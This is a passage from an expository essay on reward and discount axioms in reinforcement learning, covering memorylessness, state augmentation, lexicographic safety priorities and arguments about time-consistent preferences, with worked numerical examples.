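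γ(t₁)[u(A) − u(B)] > 0 and γ(t₂)[u(A) − u(B)] < 0.

No pair of nonnegative discounts satisfies both conditions. Bowling and colleagues also conclude that no γ(t) fits this goal, but they write out only the comparison after t₁. A discount of 1 satisfies that comparison alone if A is better than B, so the argument also needs the comparison after t₂. A discount of −1 for t₂ would satisfy both inequalities, but the axioms forbid negative discounts.

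Recording the first action in the state restores the recursion. The designer can then set the discount to 1 and give a reward of 1 for the action that differs from the first. This goal needs only one extra state, but others need many more.

| What the goal depends on | Copies of each state |
|---|---|
| Which of two actions came first | 2 |
| The day of the year | 365 |
| The last ten actions, with four available each time | 1,048,576 |
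| The whole trajectory so far | No limit |

A learner that stores a separate value for each state has to learn the value of every copy from experience. The designer can often save memory by recording only the events that affect the reward. Abel and others do this with a finite-state machine in later work that Bowling and colleagues cite. The automata for temporal logic record progress towards a goal in much the same way.

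If the state records the whole trajectory, memorylessness no longer rules anything out. The axiom, in the form Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use, compares futures that start from the same state. Each state now has only one possible past, so two different pasts can never lead to conflicting rankings in the same state. Any preferences that satisfy the expected utility axioms then fit the recursion with a discount of 1, because the reward can be the change in utility at each step.

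The discount also loses its meaning, because only one path leads to each state and we can rescale the utilities state by state to get any positive discounts without changing any choice. Memorylessness is a substantive claim only when the state leaves out part of the history, and how much it can leave out depends on the goal.

However, adding memory to the state can't reconcile the rankings of the person who switches from $110 to $100. Her rankings on day 0 and day 100 differ even though both compare the same two futures after the same hundred days of waiting. A designer building an agent for her can add a clock and follow the day-0 ranking, or let her choose again on day 100, but no state description makes the two rankings agree.

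### Priorities that allow no trade-offs

The preferences so far have all satisfied continuity, which implies that a small enough risk of disaster is worth taking for a definite gain. When Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity but keep memorylessness, utilities become lists of numbers in order of priority, and a lower number matters only when all the higher ones are equal. The recursion keeps its shape,

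u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h),

but r(t) is now a list and Γ(t) is a matrix. Unless t is terminal, the matrix has positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it, so a lower priority in the future can never affect a higher priority now. Numbers below the diagonal allow higher priorities to affect lower ones.

The main example has one infinitely bad outcome. The first number in each utility is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the probability of safety times the expected utility of the safe outcomes. An ordinary step with reward r and discount γ multiplies the future's utility by the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (r, γ), then adds (0, r). For example, a future with a 10% chance of disaster that is otherwise worth 10 has utility (−0.1, 9). If a step with reward 3 and discount 0.9 comes before it, the first number stays at −0.1 and the second becomes 3 + 3 × (−0.1) + 0.9 × 9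 = 10.8. This is the 90% probability of safety times 12, the value of the step followed by the safe future.

The 1 in the top row means that a disaster in fifty years is as bad as a disaster tomorrow. These preferences therefore rule out wanting to postpone an unavoidable disaster. They also rank any reduction in the probability of disaster, however small, above any other benefit. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such goals may be less common in practice.

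They also prove that a finite environment has a policy that is best from every state and depends only on the current state. But the proof assumes that every diagonal entry is below 1, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover their safety example.

### The case for consistency and the case against it

The simplest argument for consistency is that an inconsistent agent can do badly by its own standards. The agent that looks two steps ahead, for example, always wants a reward but never collects one. Pitis considers agreement between today's plans and tomorrow's preferences part of a minimal account of rational planning. He adds that without strong assumptions about preferences, past behaviour would reveal little about future behaviour. That argument supports having some stable structure, but other structures also make behaviour predictable, such as hyperbolic discounting with a known κ.

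The harm from inconsistency depends on the environment. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead are inconsistent in the same way, but Lattimore and Hutter note that serious trouble seems rare, presumably because most games don't reward endless delay. They also prove that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a constant discount, cause only small losses.

Evidence of how people behave does not settle the matter. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, which found little empirical support for discounted utility as a description of human behaviour. He replies that people often behave irrationally, so a theory of rational preference need not describe what they do. Bowling and colleagues similarly separate a person's goals from how she pursues them. This is a good reply if the person regrets taking the $100. If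 she still endorses both choices after careful thought, her behaviour is not a lapse, and the axiom needs a defence.

In his later paper, Pitis argues against consistency on the grounds that a consistent agent carries out the preferences of whoever decided first, even after preferences have changed. His remedy for combined objectives does this to the couple with discounts of 0.9 and 0.5. After ten steps, the patient person's wishes count about 357 times as much as the impatient person's, although the impatient person will care about that day's income as much as ever when it comes.

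Treating every time step equally also has a drawback. If the procrastinator chooses the single daily rule with the best average value, she works forever. She then gives up playing on the first day, even though by Pitis's account that would hurt no one.

Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent mixes the weights it inherited from the past with the weights it would choose afresh, giving the inherited weights a share η. He tests this on a procrastinator who, over the first ten days, gradually comes to value an occasional day of play.

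| η | Behaviour | Value by the first day's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then play every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

She never acts on her new wish for occasional play at η = 1, but she does at η = 0.9, and the plan is then only 3% worse by her first-day preferences. The loss is small because those preferences give little weight to anything after the first two weeks. With discounts closer to 1, they would give later events more weight, and departing from them after two weeks could make the plan much worse by that measure.
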